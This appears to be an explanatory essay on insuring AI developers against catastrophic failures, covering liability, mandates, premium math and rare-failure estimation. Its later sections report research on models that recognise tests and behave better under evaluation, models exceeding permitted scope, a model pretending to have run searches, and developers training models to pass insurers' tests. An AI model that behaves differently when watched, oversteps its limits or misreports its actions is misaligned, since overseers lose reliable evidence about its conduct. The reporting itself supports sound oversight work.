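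Anthropic tells investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

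Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason frontier developers might take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters more, as do overconfident founders and the fact that safety research benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it.

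He also criticises the basic model for counting only the assets a company has today, when bankruptcy would cost its owners future profits too. A start-up with $200 million in the bank and a $5 billion valuation has far more than $444 million to lose, so its owners might well choose A. The owners of a company that is already failing have little left to lose and might well choose B, because the extra $2 million might keep them in business.

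Trout is probably right about losses of $20 billion at the richest developers, but his conclusion doesn't apply to a loss of $1 trillion or to the many small companies that build on other people's models.

### Requiring assets or insurance

A judgment-proof company seldom solves the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. Full cover for B would cost at least its expected loss of $5 million a year, and $4 million of that would pay for losses that a developer with $200 million of assets would never have to bear. Shavell shows that such a company may rationally buy no insurance unless it strongly dislikes risk.

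Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell compared these remedies in 2005 and found that the better choice depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. The table applies his reasoning to two developers, assuming that insurers charge only the expected loss and that full insurance covers the whole $1 billion.

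| Rule | Developer with $200 million | Developer with $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Picks B | Picks A |
| At least $450 million of assets | Raises $250 million and picks A, or leaves | Picks A |
| Full insurance, priced separately for A and B | Picks A | Picks A |
| Full insurance, one price for both | Picks B | Picks B |

If insurers can tell A from B, they charge $5 million a year for B and $0.5 million for A. Both developers then choose A, and each pays for the whole expected harm. Shavell proves that in such cases the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement.

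Compulsory insurance can do harm if insurers can't tell A from B. Without insurance, the developer with $600 million chose A because it feared losing its own money. Full insurance removes that fear, and if the premium is the same for both, the developer has no new reason to be careful, so it switches to B. This is a real danger for AI, because Anthropic's tests couldn't clearly separate its two versions of Mythos 5.

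The insurance would still make developers pay something for the risk. If insurers assume that everyone runs B, they charge each developer $5 million a year, and any project worth less than that stops. Shavell therefore finds that compulsory insurance may be better or worse than an asset requirement when insurers can't observe care.

Asset requirements also keep out small companies that would have behaved well. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. He shows that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. In the developer example, $450 million of assets is enough to make the developer choose A, and requiring the full $1 billion would only exclude more companies.

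Insurance that starts paying only after the company has exhausted its own assets would keep more of the benefit of both. Gabriel Weil prefers this design, according to Trout. The developer with $600 million would lose all of it before the insurer paid the remaining $400 million, so it would still choose A, even if the insurer charged the same price for both systems. The developer with $200 million would still choose B, though it would have to pay a premium for the other $800 million of risk. However, victims might have to wait for a bankruptcy court before the insurer paid them.

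Shavell also considers making a richer party liable for the injurer's harm if that party has some control over the injurer. For AI, that could mean making the developer of a model liable alongside a small deployer, as the EU's Product Liability Directive sometimes does. The developer can usually pay more, and it can retrain the model. Shavell adds that companies can borrow against future earnings to pay an insurance premium, whereas a driver with little money can't borrow against the pleasure of driving. Compulsory insurance is therefore less likely to prevent worthwhile business activity than worthwhile driving.

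### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed requiring developers of frontier AI models to insure against events that cause catastrophic losses, or easily could have. Under the proposal, which is based on how liability works for nuclear power, developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. Trout argued that a cap does no harm if it is well above what a company could pay anyway, and suggested that raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. A $200 billion cap is above Anthropic's cash, but it could be below what the largest technology companies could pay, in which case it would reduce what they would have to pay.

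By 2025 Trout no longer thought that inability to pay was the main problem, but he still wanted an insurance mandate. He argued against a broad one that would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under such a mandate, he expected insurers to compete on price, mostly wait to see what claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. He expected the largest companies to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would examine their risks.

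A $100 million policy would also be too small in the example. Together with the developer's $200 million of assets, it would put $300 million at stake, so the developer would save only $1.35 million a year by choosing A, even if the insurer priced the two systems perfectly.

Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate for the few developers at the frontier. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, and insurers couldn't exclude those catastrophes. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and couldn't be a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He expects the private market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes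 that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't.

Trout's design does little for the judgment-proof problem, since frontier developers include some of the richest companies. A law meant only to guarantee payment would let Alphabet insure itself and would focus on smaller firms. Trout would ban captive insurers because he wants an outsider to challenge developers' beliefs about their own risks, and that challenge may be useful even if every developer can pay. His employer would probably gain from more demand for AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

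The narrow mandate is still the better place to start. An insurer could inspect a handful of developers closely enough to have some chance of telling A from B, but it couldn't do that for thousands of deployers. Shavell finds that these requirements tend to do harm when a company's only potential victims are its customers, who can take the risk into account when they buy, and this supports the focus on third parties. But customers may not know about the risk from rarely expressed dispositions, so they would need some protection as well.

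A narrow mandate would miss small companies that run downloaded models. The model's developer may be in another country, and the deployer may own almost nothing. At the prices Trout expects, $450 million of cover would cost such a deployer $27 million to $45 million a year. Requiring it would keep nearly all small deployers, including the careful ones, out of dangerous work.

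## How an insurer turns a rare loss into a yearly premium

Insurers sell cover for events that most of their customers will never experience, such as a house burning down. They spread the cost of a few large losses over all their customers and over the years between losses. A developer that insures against a $1 billion failure therefore starts paying for it in the first year, even if no failure occurs.

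### From expected loss to premium

The insurer starts from the expected loss, which is $5 million a year for System B and $0.5 million for System A.

The customer usually pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. For a loss S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays min(max(S − D, 0), C). With a deductible of $100 million and a limit of $500 million, a $1 billion failure would cost the developer the first $100 million and the insurer the next $500 million. The last $400 million would fall on the developer, or on the victims if it couldn't pay. The insurer's expected payment for B would be $2.5 million a year instead of $5 million.

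The insurer then adds a loading to cover its expenses, its profit, the cost of its capital and the chance that its estimates are wrong. The cost of capital matters most for rare losses. Suppose an insurer fully covers 100 developers that run B, their failures are independent, and each pays $7.5 million a year, which is the expected loss plus 50%. The insurer collects $750 million a year and expects to pay out $500 million. It has a 61% chance of paying nothing in a given year, but a single claim costs more than it collects. It also has a 9% chance of two or more claims, which would require at least $1.25 billion beyond the premiums. Investors who provide that money want a return on it.

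With full cover and a 50% loading, A's premium is $0.75 million a year and B's is $7.5 million. B earns $2 million more than A but costs $6.75 million more to insure, so a developer that has to buy full cover does better with A.

A 50% loading is probably too low. Trout reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, which means charging 1.7 to 2.5 times the expected loss. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies buying AI insurance, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate charge for extreme losses, proportional to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average is $100 million for B and $10 million for A.

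In practice the charge for capital may differ much less between A and B, because the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion for either. Suppose it adds $20 million a year to both premiums. A then costs $20.75 million and B costs $27.5 million. The gap is still $6.75 million, so the developer prefers A, but it might decide to run neither system or to go without insurance. This is a realistic worry because Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for catastrophe cover, which would be $60 million to $100 million a year for $1 billion of cover.

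### One price for both systems

Suppose the insurer can't tell A from B and insures equal numbers of each. The average expected loss is $2.75 million, so with the 50% loading everyone pays about $4.1 million. Because A and B pay the same premium, B keeps its $2 million advantage.

A's developers are also paying $4.1 million for cover that should cost them $0.75 million. Those who know their system is safe will drop the cover if the law allows it. The insurer's remaining customers are then mostly running B, so it must raise its price towards $7.5 million, which drives out more of A's developers. This is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance.

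It happens only if customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Trout and colleagues think this will usually be true of AI agents, because companies with similar systems can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, and the results varied dramatically even though the models were similar in ability and age. With a disposition that a model rarely expresses, however, the developer may know as little as the insurer. Customers then have no reason to leave, so the pool survives, but they also have no reason to switch to A.

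Xu and colleagues used 25,000 simulated jobs done by AI agents to estimate how unfair a single price could be. When every customer of a product paid the same price, those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. Pricing each job from the customer's assets and a log of the agent's actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers wrote the rules for calculating losses from the logs, so an insurer facing real claims would probably make larger errors.

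An insurer can use an imperfect test to tell A from B. Suppose half of all systems are B, and a test that rates each system as safe or risky is right 80% of the time. A system rated safe then has a 20% chance of being B, so its premium is 1.5 × (0.8 × $0.5 million + 0.2 × $5 million), or $2.1 million. The table shows premiums in millions of dollars a year.

| Test is right | Premium if rated safe | Premium if rated risky | A pays on average | B pays on average | Developer's choice |
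|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | B |
| 70% | 2.78 | 5.48 | 3.59 | 4.67 | B |
| 80% | 2.10 | 6.15 | 2.91 | 5.34 | A |
| 100% | 0.75 | 7.50 | 0.75 | 7.50 | A |

The developer switches to A once the test is correct about 77% of the time. A less accurate test would still make the premiums fairer, but it wouldn't change the developer's choice.

### Why a clean record earns almost no discount

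Insurers often set a customer's price partly from its own past claims, which is known as experience rating. A driver who has had three accidents in five years pays more than one who has had none. Accidents are partly bad luck, though, so actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices) have to decide how much weight a record deserves. They call this weight credibility, or Z, and it runs from 0 to 1:

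new estimate = Z × the record + (1 − Z) × other information

In an example from Mahler and Dean's *Credibility* (2001), the current insurance rate for carpenters is $10, but recent claims suggest that it should be $5. If the insurer gave recent claims a weight, Z, of 0.5, the new rate would be $7.50.

Under a common standard, an insurer gives a claims record full weight when it contains enough claims that their number has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true average. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate and their average number is n, the standard deviation of that number is √n. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the standard requires 0.05n = 1.645√n. This gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

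Dividing the number of claims needed by the yearly claim rate gives the years of cover needed. If 4 homes in 100 have a claim each year, an insurer needs about 27,000 years of cover, which it could collect in one year from 27,000 homes. B fails once in 200 years, so the insurer needs about 216,000 years of cover, which would take more than 2,000 years to collect from 100 customers.

That is only enough to estimate how often claims happen. To estimate their total cost, the insurer also has to allow for differences in claim size. According to Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, it should multiply the standard by 1 + (σ/μ)², where μ is the average claim size and σ is the standard deviation of claim sizes. If σ is three times μ, the insurer needs ten times as many claims.

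The 5% standard is strict, and Mahler and Dean acknowledge that choosing it is a matter of judgment. An insurer that accepted being within 30% of the true rate would need only 30 claims. For B, 30 claims would still take 6,000 policy-years, or 60 years with 100 customers, and no AI model will stay on sale that long.

A smaller record gets a partial weight, Z, equal to the square root of n/1,082, where n is the expected number of claims. Ten years of B produce 0.05 claims on average, so Z is about 0.7%, and ten years without a claim would lower a $7.5 million premium by roughly $51,000.

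Bayesian reasoning, which updates a starting guess as evidence arrives, gives a similar answer. If an insurer starts out thinking A and B are equally likely, ten years without a failure raise the probability of A only from 50% to 51%, so its estimate of the expected loss falls from $2.75 million to $2.70 million. A single failure would raise the estimate to $4.6 million, because B is ten times more likely than A to fail. Experience rating therefore penalises B only after a failure has caused $1 billion of damage.

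The penalty may come even later if the harm takes years to appear. Trout notes that insurers may then struggle to work out which customer, or which of its actions, was responsible. He also mentions a suggestion that insurers' staff underprice such risks to win business now and leave the losses to their successors. Insurers would face the same temptation with B. An insurer that charged $2 million a year to cover one developer would have a 95% chance of collecting $20 million over ten years without paying a claim, and it would take customers from an insurer that charged the right price.

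### Pricing what an inspector can see

Fire insurers can price a building before it has had any claim by using feature rating, which bases the price on characteristics that somebody can inspect. F. C. Moore's Universal Mercantile Schedule, introduced in 1893, was a landmark in the method, according to *Fire Insurance Ratemaking*. A schedule of this kind starts from a rate for a standard building, adds charges for hazards and subtracts allowances for good features. *Revision of Rates Applicable to a Class of Property Fire Insurance* describes inspectors judging a building's deficiencies against set standards and making allowances for protection devices. An owner who installs sprinklers can therefore pay a lower premium.

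Insurers still use schedules like this. One American system scores towns from 0 to 105.5 on their fire services and water supply, and another uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well they enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents. An underwriter, who decides whom to insure and at what price, would ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends actions, and how closely people supervise it. The underwriter would also ask who manages AI risk at the company and whether they can explain its main safeguards.

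Fire insurers had enough fires to check whether a schedule's charges were roughly right, but nobody has a record of billion-dollar AI failures to compare with a score. Feature rating can separate A from B only if tests can reveal B's disposition before it does harm. Nuclear insurers have a similar problem, because serious reactor accidents are so rare. They inspect each plant and add a surcharge for the problems they find. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index, which is reassuring, although all three could miss the same danger.

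A discount also has to be large enough to change the developer's choice. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear premiums have differed by up to about 40%. On the $4.1 million average price, those discounts would save A's developer about $1 million and $1.65 million, less than the $2 million it gives up by not using B. Some workers' compensation insurers allow themselves to charge up to 40% below or above the standard rate, according to filings listed by the Texas Department of Insurance. That range would make A's premium $3.3 million lower than B's, enough to change the choice, though still far short of the tenfold difference in risk.

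### A formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose an outline of how to price cover for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

*Severity* is the cost of an incident, which insurers can estimate from past incidents, with or without AI, and from red teaming, where testers try to make a system fail as badly as possible. *Probability* is the chance of failure per unit of use. Until there is enough claims data, insurers would estimate it by running the system through simulations of its normal work. *Exposure* is how much the customer uses the system, ideally measured from traffic, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much work it gives to AI.

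The remaining factors adjust the result. *System specification* lowers the premium for better safeguards, such as a design that guarantees outside text can't give the agent orders, rather than a filter that a clever attacker might get past. *Sector* accounts for mistakes costing more in finance than in managing a shop's stock. The *accumulation loading* covers the risk that one cause, such as a defect in a widely used model, leads to claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues consider this loading the most uncertain part of the price.

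Suppose B causes a $1 billion loss once in 200 million jobs, and a customer gives it a million jobs a year. The first three terms give an expected loss of $5 million a year. With invented factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for finance and 1.2 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the insurer charges $8 million a year. For A, it charges $0.8 million.

The formula would distinguish A from B only if the probability estimate were right, and the proposed way of estimating it is poorly suited to dispositions that rarely show. A and B will look alike in simulations of normal work, since neither fails there. Red teaming might expose the difference, but the proposal uses it mainly to estimate severity, and both systems can do $1 billion of damage. An insurer would do better to estimate how often the dangerous situation arises and, separately, how often each system misbehaves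 in it.

The second number would be useful on its own. In Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, the two newer models did severe harm about 40% as often as Claude Mythos 5. If the exercise resembles the real situation, an insurer could charge about 40% as much to cover that kind of failure in the newer models, without knowing how often the situation comes up. It would still have to guess the overall price level.

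Trout and colleagues also recommend that, for now, policies for companies that build on other developers' models exclude losses caused by failures of those models, because one defect could affect thousands of customers. The exclusion protects insurers, but a deployer with such a policy would pay the same premium whether it used A or B, so the price would not reflect the model's disposition.

### Terms that keep the customer careful

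Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers limit it partly through price and partly through contract terms.

A deductible leaves the customer with part of each loss, but it gives little incentive to reduce risk when losses are rare. If A and B cost the same to insure, choosing A under a $10 million deductible saves the developer an average of only $45,000 a year. To outweigh B's extra $2 million, the deductible would have to be about $444 million, which is also how much an uninsured developer must have in assets before it chooses A. A co-payment, a fixed percentage of each loss, would have to be about 44%.

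The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that deductibles and co-payments are just an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small ones can have a large effect on behaviour, but the evidence he cites comes from health insurance, where people often make small decisions about their care. Abraham and Schwarcz seem to be right about a loss that happens once in 200 years.

Insurers can also make cover conditional on precautions. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. These conditions work even when the insurer can't say how much a precaution reduces the risk. But the insurer has to know which precautions matter, so conditions are better at preventing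 known failures than new ones.

Somebody has to check that the customer keeps to the conditions. Trout and colleagues propose a thorough audit at the start, new tests every quarter and another full audit every year. Customers would get time to fix any problems, and those who didn't fix them would face a higher premium or lose their cover. Losing cover is a serious threat if the law or important clients require insurance. Otherwise a developer could carry on without it.

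An insurer can also refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms. This punishes a developer that can afford to compensate its victims. If the developer can't afford to, the victims bear the loss, so a law that made insurance compulsory to protect third parties would probably need to restrict refusals.

### Which year's policy pays

Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example writes a flaw into widely used software in 2027, thieves find the flaw in 2032, and the victims sue in 2033. Under an *occurrence* policy, the 2027 insurer pays, because the incident happened while its policy was running. Under a *claims-made* policy, the 2033 insurer pays, because the claim arrived that year.

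Occurrence policies are better for victims because the cover survives even if the developer closes in 2030. But an insurer selling one in 2027 has to set its price without knowing what anyone will discover over the following decades. This hurt insurers badly with asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to enormous lawsuits decades later.

Claims-made policies let insurers raise the price when they learn something new. If researchers worked out in 2029 how to detect B's disposition, the developer's next premium could reflect all the work B had already done, which would give the developer a reason to fix that work. But a developer that closes, or can't find an insurer willing to renew, has no cover for its past work unless it bought extra time for reporting claims.

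Weil recommends yearly policies that cover everything a developer does, with the premium changing as its activities change. Workers' compensation insurers already do this by basing the premium on an estimate of the employer's wage bill and correcting it at the end of the year. Weil would have the insurer reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, the release of a model for anyone to download, or new abilities that earlier tests hadn't covered. Routine updates would stay under the existing policy.

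Frequent repricing could also discourage developers from looking for problems. If a developer paying the premium for A ran a new test and found that it had B, its premium would rise from $0.75 million to $7.5 million. Weil's surcharge for unclear evidence could remove that disincentive. If the insurer charged every untested system the premium for B, a developer with A could save $6.75 million a year by proving it, and a developer with B would gain nothing by avoiding the test.

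## What tests and incident records reveal about failures not yet seen

In the last section's example, a developer that could prove it was running System A rather than System B would save $6.75 million a year in premiums. That proof would have to come from tests and minor incidents, because even System B causes its $1 billion loss only about once in 200 years.

### How much a clean test proves

If a system's true chance of failure in each job is p, the chance that it completes n test jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n such jobs, an insurer that wants to be 95% sure can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 jobs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes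 about three million jobs without a failure.

The pricing example assumed that B causes a $1 billion loss once in 200 million jobs. Ruling out that failure rate would take 600 million jobs without a failure. A developer that ran one million jobs would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no failure even if B were present. Its clean record would show only that the failure rate is below three per million jobs, which would still allow three $1 billion losses a year for a customer running a million jobs a year.

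Testing a model directly in a dangerous situation takes far fewer runs than testing it on randomly chosen jobs. If a model did no severe harm in 150 runs of Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, the rule of three would put its rate of severe harm in that situation below 2%. If the situation comes up in one job out of ten million, the model would fail this way at most once in 500 million jobs. Supporting the same claim with randomly chosen jobs would take 1.5 billion of them. But the one-in-ten-million figure is a guess, and the result covers only a situation that somebody has already thought of.

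The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, but developers often write many versions of a few scenarios. Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model had often mentioned that it was being tested, and the suite consisted of similar variants of three scenarios, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. If a developer runs each of three scenarios 1,000 times, and the scenario alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the developer has run three independent tests instead of 3,000. Three clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

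Small changes in a test can greatly change its results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely answer was counted, but with 74% at least once when 10,000 answers to each were collected. Innocent rewording could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a clean result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

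### Replaying real work

Developers can make tests more representative by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes one such method. The researchers cut off customers' conversations with an older model after a customer's message and let the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the misbehaviour.

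The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replays predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. For the kinds of banned content that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall, because many rates had hardly changed.

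The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An insurer that underestimated B by the same factor would charge about $0.36 million a year, less than the fair premium for A, instead of $7.5 million. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

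Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in one million replays, where the chance of seeing it is about 10%. Their ChatGPT data also excluded business customers and coding agents, whose failures may be the most expensive. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, they used another model to imitate the files and services an agent would encounter. An automated judge asked to pick the real session from each pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

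Insurers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use public ones. Estimates from replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That would be accurate enough to price common chatbot mistakes.

### Forecasting from the worst answers

Counting only failures misses any cases where a model answered safely but came close to answering dangerously. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a particular bad answer to each test question, then examined how the highest probability grew as they asked more questions.

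Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions. If the points lie on a straight line, the researchers extend the line to the number of questions customers will ask.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 questions and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the bad answer, even though the developer probably saw no failure in its 1,000 tests.

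To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low lead insurers to set premiums too low.

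The method has two main limits for pricing. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so staying within that range for 200 million jobs would take 200,000 test questions. The method also assumes that customers ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. If B misbehaves only when several odd conditions coincide and no test question combines them, the ten highest scores will come from unrelated questions and the forecast will miss this tendency.

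### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. They ran tiny language models about 4.3 billion times each to find outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each method about 65,000 runs to estimate those probabilities.

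Importance sampling worked best. The tester searches for inputs that trigger the failure, tests them far more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for the difference. If a tester makes a trigger 100,000 times more common than in real life and sees 200 failures in 1,000 runs, the real rate is 0.2/100,000, or two per million. The tester has to find a trigger first, which is the hard part for B.

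The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal numbers from ordinary runs to estimate how often they would combine to produce the failure. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it might eventually suit insurers better because it doesn't need a trigger. However, Wu and Hilton used random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) as inputs and tested only single-token outputs, whereas a failure like the break-ins of 2026 takes many steps.

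Several 2026 papers extend this work:

- Angell and colleagues altered models to make them less safe, sampled their answers and corrected for the alteration. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but it estimates the danger of one question at a time.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. They generated the prompts artificially and warn that their figures are not estimates of real-world rates. An insurer could use such figures to compare A with B but not to set the overall price level.
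- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on which mistakes cost more. A method that tends to guess too high did better when underestimates were much worse than overestimates. An insurer covering catastrophes would probably prefer that method, though it would overcharge the developer of A.
- *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of rare misbehaviour. None of the earlier training methods did better than collecting real examples by brute force and training a model on them, which requires seeing the failure first.

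### When a model recognises the test

Test results help an insurer only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from every standard test suite as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. *EvalDetectBench*, by a team that included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar ability in 12 models (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

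A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one while working, or may notice and behave no differently. There is some evidence that noticing affects behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI with Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and by Anthropic, in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. Tests can therefore understate misbehaviour, but they can also overstate it. Anthropic's models partly saw through its simulations and might behave better in the real world.

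Insurers can't solve the problem by discarding the tests in which a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six openly available models internally distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model had made this distinction, and the internal signal poorly predicted which answers showed it. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

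An insurer would have faced this difficulty in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). There was reason to doubt the large discount that this result seemed to justify. Apollo Research said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because Astra showed more awareness of being tested, as the newsletter Transformer reports. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

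Suppose an insurer has a test that A always passes and B fails unless it recognises the test and behaves well. Half of all systems are B, and the insurer knows how often B passes and adjusts its prices to match. The table shows premiums in millions of dollars a year, including the usual 50% loading.

| How often B slips through | Premium after passing, which A pays | What B pays on average | Developer's choice |
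|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 7.50 | A |
| 25% of the time | 2.10 | 6.15 | A |
| 50% | 3.00 | 5.25 | A |
| 75% | 3.64 | 4.61 | B |
| 90% | 3.95 | 4.30 | B |

The developer returns to B once it slips through more than about 54% of the time. A's developer also pays for the test's weakness, because a pass no longer proves much. (A developer might also train its model to pass the insurer's test, which would have the same effect.)

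A model is much less likely to recognise a test that replays a real conversation. GPT-5.2 labelled replays as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. But replays mostly contain ordinary situations, so testers have to invent the rare, dangerous ones, which a model can recognise as tests more easily.

### What incident records leave out

An insurer can also learn from near misses, incidents that did little harm but came from failures that could have done far more. Near misses are more common than disasters, so evidence from them builds up sooner. The 2026 break-ins led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but an insurer would need a number to calculate a premium.

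Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the amount of use. Incident lists usually contain only failures, but Anthropic's July review reported both, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly range from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. The runs were also hacking tests, so the rate would not apply to customers' work.

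Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they tend to miss failures that nobody noticed or that companies settled quietly. Insurers' records can also be incomplete. Most insurance for AI agents is silent cover, meaning that a policy covers AI losses only because it doesn't mention AI. An insurer may therefore pay for an AI failure under a cyber policy without recording that AI was involved. Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine public reports with their own customers' data in a shared database. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

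Pooling claims has worked in medicine. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which turned malpractice claims into safety advice that helped reduce deaths. But AI models change faster than medical procedures. The OpenAI replay study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, so each model was the newest for only a couple of months. If claims take two years to arrive, an insurer setting prices in 2028 will be using claims about 2026 models, which may no longer be on sale.

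Old records still have some value. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so an insurer could have used the older model's rates for the newer one. A model's tendencies in unusual situations may change more abruptly. If OpenAI's test results are right, the tendency to exceed permitted limits fell from 48% to zero in one generation, and it could rise as suddenly in the next. Records can even become outdated while a model is on sale. Misbehavior rates often varied more within one release than between successive releases, possibly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions along the way.

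### How insurers priced earlier dangers

Insurers have covered dangers with little claims history before. Trout compared how they handled nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. He distinguished known unknowns, which insurers recognise but can't measure well, from unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought of.

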